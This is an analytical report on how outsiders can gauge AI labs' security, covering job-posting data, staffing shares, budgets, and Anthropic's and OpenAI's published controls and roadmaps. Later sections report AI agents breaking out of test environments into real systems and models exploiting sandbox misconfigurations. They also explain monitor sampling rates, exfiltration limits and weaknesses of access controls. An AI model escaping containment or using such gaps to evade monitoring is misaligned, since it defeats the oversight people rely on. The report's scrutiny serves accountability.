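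Even if two vacancy totals agree, they may not count the same jobs. Hansen and Sievertsen (2021), in *Measuring Vacancies*, compared official vacancy surveys in Sweden and Denmark with the registers of public employment services. The registers had about a quarter as many vacancies as the surveys, yet about 60% of the registered vacancies were missing from the surveys. Hansen and Sievertsen calculate that the true number of distinct vacancies across both sources was about 1.2 times the survey figure. So the official surveys that researchers use to check job databases are also incomplete.

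Coverage also varies by type of work. Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues found in *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?* (2024) that Lightcast's data represent regions considerably better than occupations or industries. The Washington State Employment Security Department compared Burning Glass with JOLTS for 2017–2018 and found that most industries' shares in the two sources were within three percentage points of each other. Coverage was weaker for construction, where much hiring is by word of mouth.

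Job postings cover technology jobs better than most others. O'Kane's *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* says that information technology employers are very likely to post their jobs online. They may even be over-represented. The LMI Institute's *Understanding how to use job postings better in predicting hiring activity* reports that computing and mathematical jobs made up 7% of expired postings but only 4% of workers' job changes. Martinez and Musser cite older estimates that online postings cover 60–70% of all labor demand, and a higher share for jobs that need a degree.

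These checks all cover regions, industries or whole occupations. None tests whether a database has the right number of security openings for one company, so a researcher comparing OpenAI with Anthropic should first check the database against both companies' careers pages.

### Hires without advertisements, and advertisements without hires

Many hires have no matching vacancy in the data. Davis and colleagues found that 42% of US hires were at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. Some of those jobs opened and were filled within the month, so we can't conclude that employers made 42% of hires without advertising.

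This timing problem also affects anyone who checks a careers page once a month. According to Davis and colleagues, information firms filled about 3.1% of their open vacancies each working day. At that rate, if jobs open at an even pace over a month of 26 working days, firms will fill about 30% of the new ones before the month ends, and a monthly check will miss them. Security jobs may take longer to fill, in which case the check would miss fewer, but a weekly count is still safer.

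The 42% figure can also understate unadvertised hiring. JOLTS counts an employer as recruiting even if it only spreads the word through contacts, so some hires at workplaces with a recorded vacancy involved no advertisement. Bagger and colleagues looked directly at online advertisements by Danish firms from 2003 to 2009. Posting an advertisement was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in a firm's monthly hiring rate, more than 70% above the rate without one. This implies that firms that hadn't posted an advertisement still hired at a rate of roughly 6% a month.

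Many of these unadvertised hires probably come through people the firm already knows. In the ifo Institute's *Job Ads the Most Important Means of Recruitment in Germany* (2022), 84% of firms used job ads, but 77% also called recommendations from current staff important, and 38% said approaching candidates directly played a major or medium role. These figures overlap, since an employee's friend may still apply through an ad. The figures cover German firms in general, and AI labs may rely on contacts more because experienced security engineers are scarce and a recommendation helps labs judge whom to trust.

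Internal transfers are even harder to see. Magrini (2025) acknowledges in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that employers may retrain their own staff without posting a job. JOLTS also excludes positions open only to internal candidates. If a lab moves an infrastructure engineer into security and advertises the engineer's old job, a count of postings shows demand for infrastructure even though the security team grew.

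An acquisition can add a whole team at once, and any old job postings for that team are under the acquired company's name. Postings also miss confidential searches. A lab that wants to replace its head of security has an obvious reason to search confidentially, and outsiders then can't see the need until someone announces the appointment.

For these reasons, postings undercount hiring, and the error probably grows when a company expands quickly. Dalton and his co-authors found about 2.5 new openings for workplaces with at least one online posting in a month, and the number of openings per posting rose sharply at growing workplaces. A fast-growing lab may therefore hire more people per posting than an older technology company, in which case comparing their postings would understate the lab's hiring.

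Other advertisements overstate demand. Some are evergreen listings, which stay up all year to collect names for later, much like Anthropic's "Expression of Interest" entries. Others may never have been meant to lead to a hire. Lightcast describes postings as recruitment marketing by employers "purportedly looking to fill job vacancies". There is no good measure of how many advertisements are insincere, because only the employer knows what it intended. The nearest figure is from Austria, where Mueller and two other economists reported at the same conference session that about 20% of closed vacancies had lapsed without a hire. That figure includes employers who tried to hire and failed, so it isn't a rate of fake advertisements.

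### Small numbers and zeros

The security share of a company's job postings can be misleading when the company has few openings, because a single job can change it by several percentage points. If a start-up with 20 openings, two of them in security, added one more security job, its security share would rise from 10% to 14%. The same addition at a lab with 700 openings, 35 of them in security, would raise the share from 5.00% to 5.14%. OpenAI's list was roughly that size in March 2026.

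If a company has *n* openings and a security share of *s*, one more security opening raises the share by (1 − *s*)/(*n* + 1). Reporting counts for small firms, or pooling many start-ups, is better than ranking them by percentage.

A company may also list no security openings by chance. If each of a start-up's openings has a 5% chance of being in security, a list of 20 will contain none about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. With the same 5% chance, it is practically impossible for a lab with 700 openings to have none in security.

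A company may have no security openings for at least three reasons. It may have no security function. Similarly, Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 chip design openings at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, which had no internal effort to develop its own chips. The company may instead have a full team that nobody is leaving. Davis and colleagues found that 45% of US employment was at workplaces with no vacancies at the end of the month. Or it may rely on its parent company's security staff, as DeepMind relies on Google's sales staff.

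Telling these apart requires finding out who is responsible for security and who employs them. The best source depends on the type of firm. If a lab is part of a publicly traded group, for example, the parent company's annual filings may describe who manages security.

| Type of firm | What postings miss | Direction of the error | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone lab | Referrals, internal transfers, acquired teams and outsourced work | Usually too low for hiring, especially during fast growth; evergreen listings push it up | Staff-profile data and outside assessments |
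| Lab inside a large group | Security staff whom the parent employs | Too low on the lab's own page; too high if the count takes in the whole group | The parent's filings and statements about who secures the lab |
| Chinese developer | Advertisements on domestic sites | Too low, and often zero, in US-based data | The developer's Chinese-language careers page and domestic job sites |
| Small start-up | Security duties within other jobs, and protections from the cloud provider | Too low for protection; percentages swing widely | Audit reports, and asking who is responsible for security |
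| Supplier or contractor | Which client the staff will serve | Too low for the client; too high for the supplier's own protection | Contracts, published lists of suppliers and the supplier's audit reports |

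## Security headcounts and budgets

AI companies publish very little about how many security staff they employ or how much they spend on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the size of their security teams. Job postings show how many people a company wants to add, but not how many already work there. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which at one time published both an estimate of the security staff it would need and the share it had.

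### The 5 to 10% expectation

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used to group protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2 (2025) required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security part of ASL-3 addressed theft of model weights. Anthropic required itself to invest "sufficient resources" in security, which it expected to mean "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

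Only the first of these was a requirement. The percentage was a forecast, and Anthropic could have claimed to meet the standard with 4% if it thought that was enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the company met the standard.

The forecast also assumed a limited set of attackers. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process model weights, but not employees with that access or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

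Anthropic widened that last exclusion in May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders. According to its log of policy changes, the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic did not change the staffing range, which dated from October 2024. This suggests that the range was a rule of thumb, since a figure calculated from the work needed to counter each threat would probably have changed.

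### The 5.2% that Anthropic reported

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) covers resourcing in two sentences. It reports that 5.2% of Anthropic's employees work in security and security-adjacent roles, which Anthropic says fulfills its resourcing commitment.

In the later document, the policy's expectation became a commitment, and employees "dedicated to" security became employees who "work on" it, which could include people who spend only part of their time on it. A summary table in the same document shortens the claim to security being staffed at 5.2% of employees. Someone who read only the table would think the figure excluded security-adjacent roles.

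The figure was also close to the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 people, and moving three of them out of the security-adjacent category would lower the share to 4.9%. The figure is therefore not strong evidence that Anthropic had the staff it expected to need, though a shortfall that small wouldn't matter much for security, and Anthropic had only said "roughly".

A year earlier, in May 2024, Anthropic had said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected this share to grow. The published share instead fell to 5.2%, but the team did not necessarily shrink. The number of security staff would have stayed the same if the total workforce had grown by 54% (8 ÷ 5.2 = 1.54), and would have risen if the workforce had grown faster. Anthropic may also have counted different people the second time.

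### What replaced the figure

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no staffing percentage. Anthropic probably removed the figure in the February rewrite, since its notes on later versions don't mention the change. As in version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources".

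Anthropic says in an appendix that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of AI capability. It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems. It still says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, but its examples are technical measures and testing programmes, not staff numbers. If the security share fell to 3%, Anthropic wouldn't clearly be breaking its current policy.

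For its most serious capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not estimate how many staff this would take. The old range is little help because it was for a standard that excluded targeted state attacks.

One decent reason not to set a staffing target is that AI is starting to do some of the security work. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes. Version 3.4 includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. If software takes over work that used to need ten analysts, the share of staff working on security can fall without making the company less secure.

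Still, the 5 to 10% range was one of the few benchmarks outsiders could use. Anthropic may have an internal target. It removes some material from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections, but its full-time employees can read the whole document.

### How much "security-adjacent" can add

At a company with 4,000 employees, 5 to 10% is 200 to 400 people. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in early February 2026, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), so the same share would be 100 to 200 people.

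Anthropic didn't list the roles it included in the 5.2%, and several groups are borderline. *Team Pillars*, the unsigned guide for people applying to Anthropic's security teams, lists "Compliance" and "IT & Corporate" alongside the engineering teams. An Anthropic job advertisement on Monster describes a protective function that covers intelligence, executive protection, investigations, travel security, crisis management, and environmental health and safety. Executive protection belongs in a count of security staff, but environmental health and safety probably doesn't.

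The share of employees who work in security depends heavily on which roles a company counts. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 140 are security engineers and investigators. Their share is 3.5%, well below Anthropic's range. Counting 30 compliance staff as well raises it to 4.3%, and including 35 people in physical and executive protection raises it to 5.1%, just inside the range. If the company also counts 60 IT staff, the share is 6.6%, and counting 120 safeguards staff brings it to 9.6%, near the top of the range.

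The security share of OpenAI's job openings similarly ranged from 3.7% to 9.5% across the definitions applied earlier. So two companies that both report 7% could have very different numbers of people protecting their model weights.

Security headcounts are also uncertain because some employees spend only part of their time on security. If 80 software engineers each spend a quarter of their time on it, a company could count them as 80 people or as 20 full-time equivalents. At a company of 4,000, that would be 2% or 0.5% of the workforce. A useful disclosure would give full-time equivalents for each group, so that readers could leave out the groups they don't consider security.

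### Estimates from staff profiles

When a company won't disclose what share of its staff work in security, researchers can estimate it from public career profiles. They collect profiles that name the company as the current employer, sort them by job title and description, and divide the number in security by the total. Each step can introduce errors, because some people have outdated profiles, vague job titles, or no profile.

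A prominent recent column on AI lab headcounts covers safety, not security. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published by Bloomberg in March, Olson (2026) writes that the labs declined to provide staff numbers. She asked Glass.ai, a London company that sells business intelligence, to estimate them. The Indian newspaper Mint also ran the column, under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

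Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up at most 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Olson's estimate combines people who work on aligning AI with human values, keeping AI tools secure, and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. Olson gives no separate number for security. Anthropic's 119 is about 6% of its roughly 2,000 employees. The 5.2% that Anthropic reported in 2025 counts a different group of people, so the similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence.

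The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and bug bounty participants, who are often outsiders paid for finding flaws. But Olson acknowledges that Glass.ai probably missed some relevant staff.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said its safety work was spread across its main teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That is plausible, but none of the companies gave a better number, so outsiders can't tell how far off the estimates are.

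Olson takes the small headcount as a sign that safety is a low priority. One of her own examples casts some doubt on this, because it suggests that a small research team can achieve a lot. She notes that about a dozen people, at a company of around 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize.

Some security work is done in shifts, so one engineer can't cover it alone, however skilled. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person watching for alarms at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and five or six once holidays and illness are included. A company can outsource those shifts.

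### Why profiles may miss security staff

Security staff are probably harder to find online than most of their colleagues. Attackers can use public profiles to choose phishing targets, so people with access to sensitive systems have a reason to say little about their jobs or to have no profile. Staff who investigate colleagues may also prefer not to advertise it. Guards and analysts supplied by an agency will often list the agency as their employer. Someone with the title "member of technical staff" could be training models or securing the servers that hold them.

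Profiles also lag behind internal moves, such as the reassignment of 150 engineers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

If *s* is the true security share, *v* the fraction of security staff with a usable profile and *w* the same fraction for everyone else, the estimated share is:

*sv* / (*sv* + (1 − *s*)*w*)

For example, a company with 120 security staff among 2,000 employees has a true share of 6%. If a researcher can identify 60% of the security staff from profiles, but 90% of other staff, they will find 72 security staff among 1,764 people, or 4.1%. The company would appear to be below Anthropic's old range when it was actually inside it. If the two rates, *v* and *w*, are equal, the errors cancel out, so the bias depends on whether security staff are harder to find than other employees, not on how many profiles are missing overall.

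A company could privately give a researcher its true security headcount for one date, which the researcher could use to correct estimates from profile data for other dates. Without such a check, the profile data is better for showing large changes at one company than for ranking companies with close scores.

The table lists the main published staffing figures. None of them comes with a security budget in dollars.

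| Company | Date | Figure | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Around 8% of employees | People in "security-adjacent areas" | The company |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | 5.2% of employees | Security and security-adjacent roles | The company |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 people | Safety staff, including some in security | Glass.ai, for Olson |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined | March 2026 | 373 of more than 11,000 people | Safety staff, including some in security | Glass.ai, for Olson |

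### What to divide by

Security budgets would be easier to compare than headcounts in one way, because they would include contractors, software and outside testers. Anthropic, for instance, uses outside penetration testers and security red teams who are not included in its 5.2% headcount figure. But comparing companies of different sizes usually requires expressing the budget as a percentage, and at an AI lab the choice of denominator can greatly change the result.

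The problem is the cost of computing. The table shows an invented lab that spends $10 billion a year, including $7 billion on computing to train and run its models and $300 million on ordinary office IT. It spends $150 million on security.

| Denominator | Amount | Security's share |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | $10 billion | 1.5% |
| All costs except computing | $3 billion | 5% |
| Computing and office IT | $7.3 billion | 2.1% |
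| Office IT only | $300 million | 50% |

If the lab doubles its spending on computing and changes nothing else, security falls from 1.5% to 0.9% of all costs, even though no security staff have left. Measuring security spending as a share of revenue has a similar problem, since a popular new product can double revenue within months and halve that share.

This makes ordinary industry benchmarks hard to use. They often give security spending as a share of the IT budget, based on surveys of security executives. Some of the firms that publish them sell advice, recruitment or security products to the same executives, who can use a high benchmark to argue for more money. Even with an accurate benchmark, it would be unclear which of a lab's computers count as IT. If the benchmark were 10%, the invented lab should be spending either $30 million or $730 million on security, depending on which computers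 count. Its actual $150 million is five times the first figure and about a fifth of the second.

It makes sense for security spending to rise with computing, because a larger cluster has more machines to protect and the models trained on it may be more valuable to a thief. But there's no obvious reason for the two to rise at the same rate, since much of the cost of building a good system for controlling access to model weights is the same whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

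Security's share of employees avoids the computing problem but, like its share of job openings, it falls when a lab hires many salespeople. The new staff create some extra security work, since each has a laptop and a login that someone could steal. But most of them should have no access to model weights, so the team protecting the weights wouldn't need to grow as fast as the company.

For most purposes, the best figures would be a lab's total full-time security staff and total security spending, each with a list of what it includes. A lab's security needs depend heavily on who is trying to break in, and a hostile state could spend the same amount on an attack whether the lab's revenue was $1 billion or $50 billion.

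## What companies say about their own security

Staff numbers and budgets show how much a company puts into security, but outsiders depend mostly on the company's own account to learn what the staff have built. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in looking secure. Anthropic publishes a list of controls and says which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. OpenAI's account is broader and less specific.

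### Anthropic's main controls

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls when it put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025. In its report on the change, it describes some of them and considers its limits on outbound data the most experimental.

These limits cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Stealing two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at 125 megabytes per second, but about 23 days at one megabyte per second. The longer the copying takes, the better the chance that someone notices and cuts the connection. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary, gave no figure for the rate, and said it expected to reach a rate low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

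Under two-person authorisation, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. This protects against the theft of a single account, because the thief still has to deceive the approver. Two employees working together could get around it, and so could one employee who gives a plausible reason to a colleague too busy to check it.

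Anthropic also restricts staff devices to approved software, so an employee who opens an infected attachment is less likely to start a malicious program. Anthropic claims only that this restriction, together with its monitoring of devices, blocks less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker may be able to misuse an approved program, such as a web browser.

Anthropic added two further controls in a 2026 hardening effort. It cut the number of accounts, including automated ones used by software, with standing access (permission that is always switched on) to systems that contain weights or customer data, leaving fewer such accounts for an attacker to steal. Its internal services must also now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, an intruder on one machine could pretend to be a trusted service and request data from another service.

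Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first in a series on the dangers its models pose, describes several more controls. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own computer. Another control prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, which addresses RAND's example of the company that guards one copy of its weights carefully but loses a second.

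### Attackers outside the standard

ASL-3 does not aim to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, employees with access to the systems that process model weights, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

Anthropic calls the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders", a confusing term because it describes their access, not their skill. It covers a careless researcher who is allowed to request temporary access but not a skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a basic insider. Two-person authorisation mostly restrains people who can request access, and these are the insiders the standard doesn't claim to stop. It is still worth having because it also hinders outsiders who take over those people's accounts.

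A company could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's similarly named SL3, because only SL3 is meant to stop an employee with sensitive access.

Anthropic excluded states because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. This makes some sense for a standard designed around chemical and biological weapons, which some states can already make. It is a weaker reason not to worry about theft in general, because a state might want the weights for its own hackers or companies.

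By February 2026 Anthropic explained the exclusions more plainly, saying that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had achieved. It repeated the exclusions in its second Risk Report, published in August. According to a security blogger's reading of that report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

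It also expects the problem to get harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies and attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive if Anthropic's own safeguards make it harder to misuse Claude through a normal account or to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

One dispute is whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that such teams at Amazon and Google could take Claude's weights from the data centres Anthropic uses, though at great risk to their business and reputation. If so, Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The argument relies on standard practice in data centres, not on an inspection of the ones that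 hold Claude. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, access approval for model deployments, protection against insider threats, and penetration testing. This partly answers the objection, but a contractual requirement doesn't show that a partner's own engineers couldn't get around the controls.

### The 2026 hardening effort

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic said in August that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences. Its newest model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's access controls and monitoring weren't built for, and new infrastructure was appearing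 too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up.

That spring, Anthropic had already admitted in a risk update on Mythos Preview that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks at the time, but it said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February. If 5.2% of them worked in security, as in 2025, the permanent security team had about 104 people, fewer than the number of engineers reassigned. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150 worked on security itself, and a product engineer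 would need time to become useful at it.

The teams reduced standing access, made services verify each other, and set Anthropic's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Programs now need specific permission to reach the internet, which hinders both a thief and an agent that has left its permitted area. Anthropic also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments for its workloads, and improved its monitoring of individual machines.

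Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This was a sensible approach, because a fixed end date would let teams leave before finishing the work. But Anthropic didn't publish the criteria or say which teams hadn't met them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

The hardening effort missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for Anthropic. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests in a third-party environment.

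Anthropic calls those incidents partly "a failure of operational security", but it also says that its internal security posture wasn't a contributing factor. Both statements can be true if "internal" covers only Anthropic's own systems, since somebody had left internet access open in the outside environment. The distinction matters less for containment than Anthropic's admission that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

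Since then Anthropic has built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk cyber tests to more isolated environments. It has asked outside testers to keep their environments offline by default, check this before every evaluation, and tell the model explicitly what it may and may not access.

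Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which compromised outside systems. These findings cover only evaluations run in Anthropic's own sandbox tooling.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more useful than most corporate promises because it has dates, a change log and an archive of former goals. The table shows the status of its main security goals as of 19 October 2026.

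| Goal | Target date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had started two by 2 April |
| List the components of an extremely secure workplace and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical controls |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic |
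| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make broad security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic added goals in October |

The moonshots are research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic listed candidate projects in February, and its *Previous goals* preserves the list. The candidates included continuously vetting staff in high-risk roles and identifying the company's most valuable training methods so that it could give them extra protection. Anthropic instead chose a small-scale model of an extremely secure workplace and a way to verify model outputs, though it may have pursued the vetting and training-method projects outside the moonshots.

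On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure workplace project from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into its broader improvements. The postponement fits its later account of the April hardening effort. The log entry about it is decent evidence that the effort was real, because Anthropic wrote it months before the July incidents and so could not have been responding to them.

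In the same entry, Anthropic said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a thief in another country can't simply copy the weights out. RAND's SL5 requires one for weights except in production use. Anthropic also said powerful AI might arrive in that time, so its doubts imply that a powerful model might exist before the strongest known protection for it does.

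By October Anthropic sounded more optimistic. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". That falls short of moving research onto an isolated network, and Anthropic didn't explicitly withdraw its doubts.

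"Broadly achieved" is a fair description of the digital part of this project, but a generous one of the project as a whole. Anthropic's deadline was for a list of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and building working prototypes goes beyond that. But Anthropic also promised in the project description to simulate physical security controls, and it says it focused on other work instead. Its October update included no cost estimate or timeline.

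The output verification project is easier to judge. It addresses sabotage, in which an attacker secretly alters a model after training. Anthropic's prototype, which runs on its production systems, checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Finding the fault is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the checks would catch someone trying to avoid detection.

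Anthropic's largest security goal, and the hardest to check, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It argues that security depends on the weakest link and so requires getting many small things right. If so, completing a majority of the list could still leave the worst gap open. In October Anthropic added goals for platform security and for the physical security of data centres, which it says matter more as it builds its own.

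By contrast, one of the roadmap's safeguards goals had a clear test. Anthropic said it would build a method that found ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty did. In October it reported results on 24 comparisons. A security goal could be tested in a similar way, such as by counting the accounts with standing access to model weights.

### Monitoring Anthropic's own agents

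The August Risk Report has some of the most specific published figures on containment. According to rud.is, one monitor covered all the extended reasoning output from Anthropic's common agent tools. A newer monitor, which also had access to the model's instructions, checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools and 0.02% of everything else. After software filtered out false alarms, researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand.

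Sampling 0.2% of requests can catch long campaigns but will usually miss short ones, and an agent can do a lot of damage in 10 requests. If the monitor samples each request independently, it has about a 2% chance of catching at least one request from a 10-request incident, and about an 86% chance for a 1,000-request incident.

rud.is points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It didn't give new sampling rates, so the coverage may be wide but still thin.

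thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is doubtful about the larger plan. Anthropic intends to finish the moonshots and the central records of AI development, among other goals, before its models can automate AI research. He thinks that Anthropic isn't close to achieving all of them, and that even excellent security would deal with theft and perhaps internal misuse while leaving most of the dangers of automated research untouched. That is a fair limit on what security can do, though it isn't a reason to do less of it.

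### OpenAI's account

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, described how OpenAI protects itself. He wrote the post in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken through its research infrastructure and into another company's systems. He concedes that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. His account has four parts:

- OpenAI uses its models to check code changes, find flaws and help developers fix them before release.
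- Its models watch its infrastructure continuously and sort security alerts.
- Its models look for routes that an attacker could take, such as accounts with more access than they need.
- OpenAI continues to invest in ordinary controls, including network isolation, monitoring and limited access, so that several independent controls would have to fail before a catastrophe.

The most specific claim is that AI triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. This is plausible, since sorting alerts is repetitive and large companies get many of them. But "triage" could mean summarising an alert, ranking it or closing it. Brockman advises other organisations to start by having an agent review old alerts while a person makes every decision, and to let it close narrowly defined false alarms automatically only in the final stage. He doesn't say which stage OpenAI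 has reached, except that people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

The share of alerts that AI handles also doesn't measure how often it makes mistakes. If 10 alerts a year came from real intrusions and a model wrongly dismissed 3% of such alerts, the chance that it would dismiss at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Tired analysts might do worse. Brockman doesn't give an error rate for either the AI or the analysts, so readers can't tell whether AI triage makes OpenAI safer.

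In Brockman's small-scale example of the method, ChatGPT found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. He thinks many of the issues probably weren't exploitable by themselves. A simple website is also very different from a research cluster, where a fix can break other people's work and an agent with permission to make changes is itself a valuable target for attackers.

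The post is partly advice to other companies and recommends several OpenAI products, though Brockman says there are plenty of competitors to consider. This gives him a commercial reason to emphasise AI over ordinary security controls. He covers those controls, his last category, in one paragraph, though they probably matter at least as much as AI for protecting model weights. He doesn't name any attackers that OpenAI thinks it would fail to stop.

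Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Delaying the release reduces the danger from users but doesn't protect the weights, which are worth stealing even before release. Brockman says OpenAI is strengthening its safety requirements in response to what its models can do, but he doesn't list the new ones.

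| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI, in Brockman's post |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name specific controls on access to weights? | Yes | No, only general types of control |
| Does it say which attackers are out of scope? | Yes | No |
| Does it give dates for future work? | Yes, in the roadmap | No |
| Does it admit specific failures? | Yes, including the missed evaluations | Yes, it underestimated its models |

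### Comparing other developers

The same questions can reasonably be asked of statements by Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek. Having a frontier safety framework doesn't answer them, because a framework can promise protection for future models without describing the controls in place today. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its view that nobody can yet stop targeted state attacks is still a useful comparison. A developer that claims it can stop them should have strong evidence.

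Security statements from Google and Microsoft need careful reading because both companies also host other companies' models. Anthropic offers Claude through their cloud platforms and Amazon's, so these companies' controls help protect a competitor's model. A statement about cloud security may describe how well Google protects its customers but not who inside Google DeepMind can copy Gemini's weights.

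The most useful details from Meta and xAI would be how many people have standing access to unreleased weights and which insiders their protections are meant to stop. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its released models, so its statements about user data, training methods and unreleased models matter most.

### What outsiders can check

Redaction is often justified. A list of the accounts that can bypass a control, for example, would be very useful to a thief. According to rud.is, Anthropic also withheld the known weaknesses of its agent monitoring from the August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A model that had read about them might be able to exploit them.

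However, redaction can remove information that readers need to judge a company's security. The February report listed ten controls on weight security, with one marked redaction, on two-person authorisation. The August report also lists ten, but according to rud.is it withholds caveats on six without identifying which six. Those caveats could be minor exceptions or major gaps, so the list is best read as ten controls that exist in some form but may not all work everywhere.

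Anthropic gives the full roadmap to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. These arrangements make it riskier for the company to use redactions to hide something, though the public still can't see what was redacted.

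Selective reporting is harder to detect than redaction because nothing marks what is missing. Anthropic does publish embarrassing material, and thezvi praises it for sharing its failures. But a company can report only the failures it knows about. Anthropic discovered its July incidents through an investigation it began after OpenAI disclosed an incident at OpenAI.

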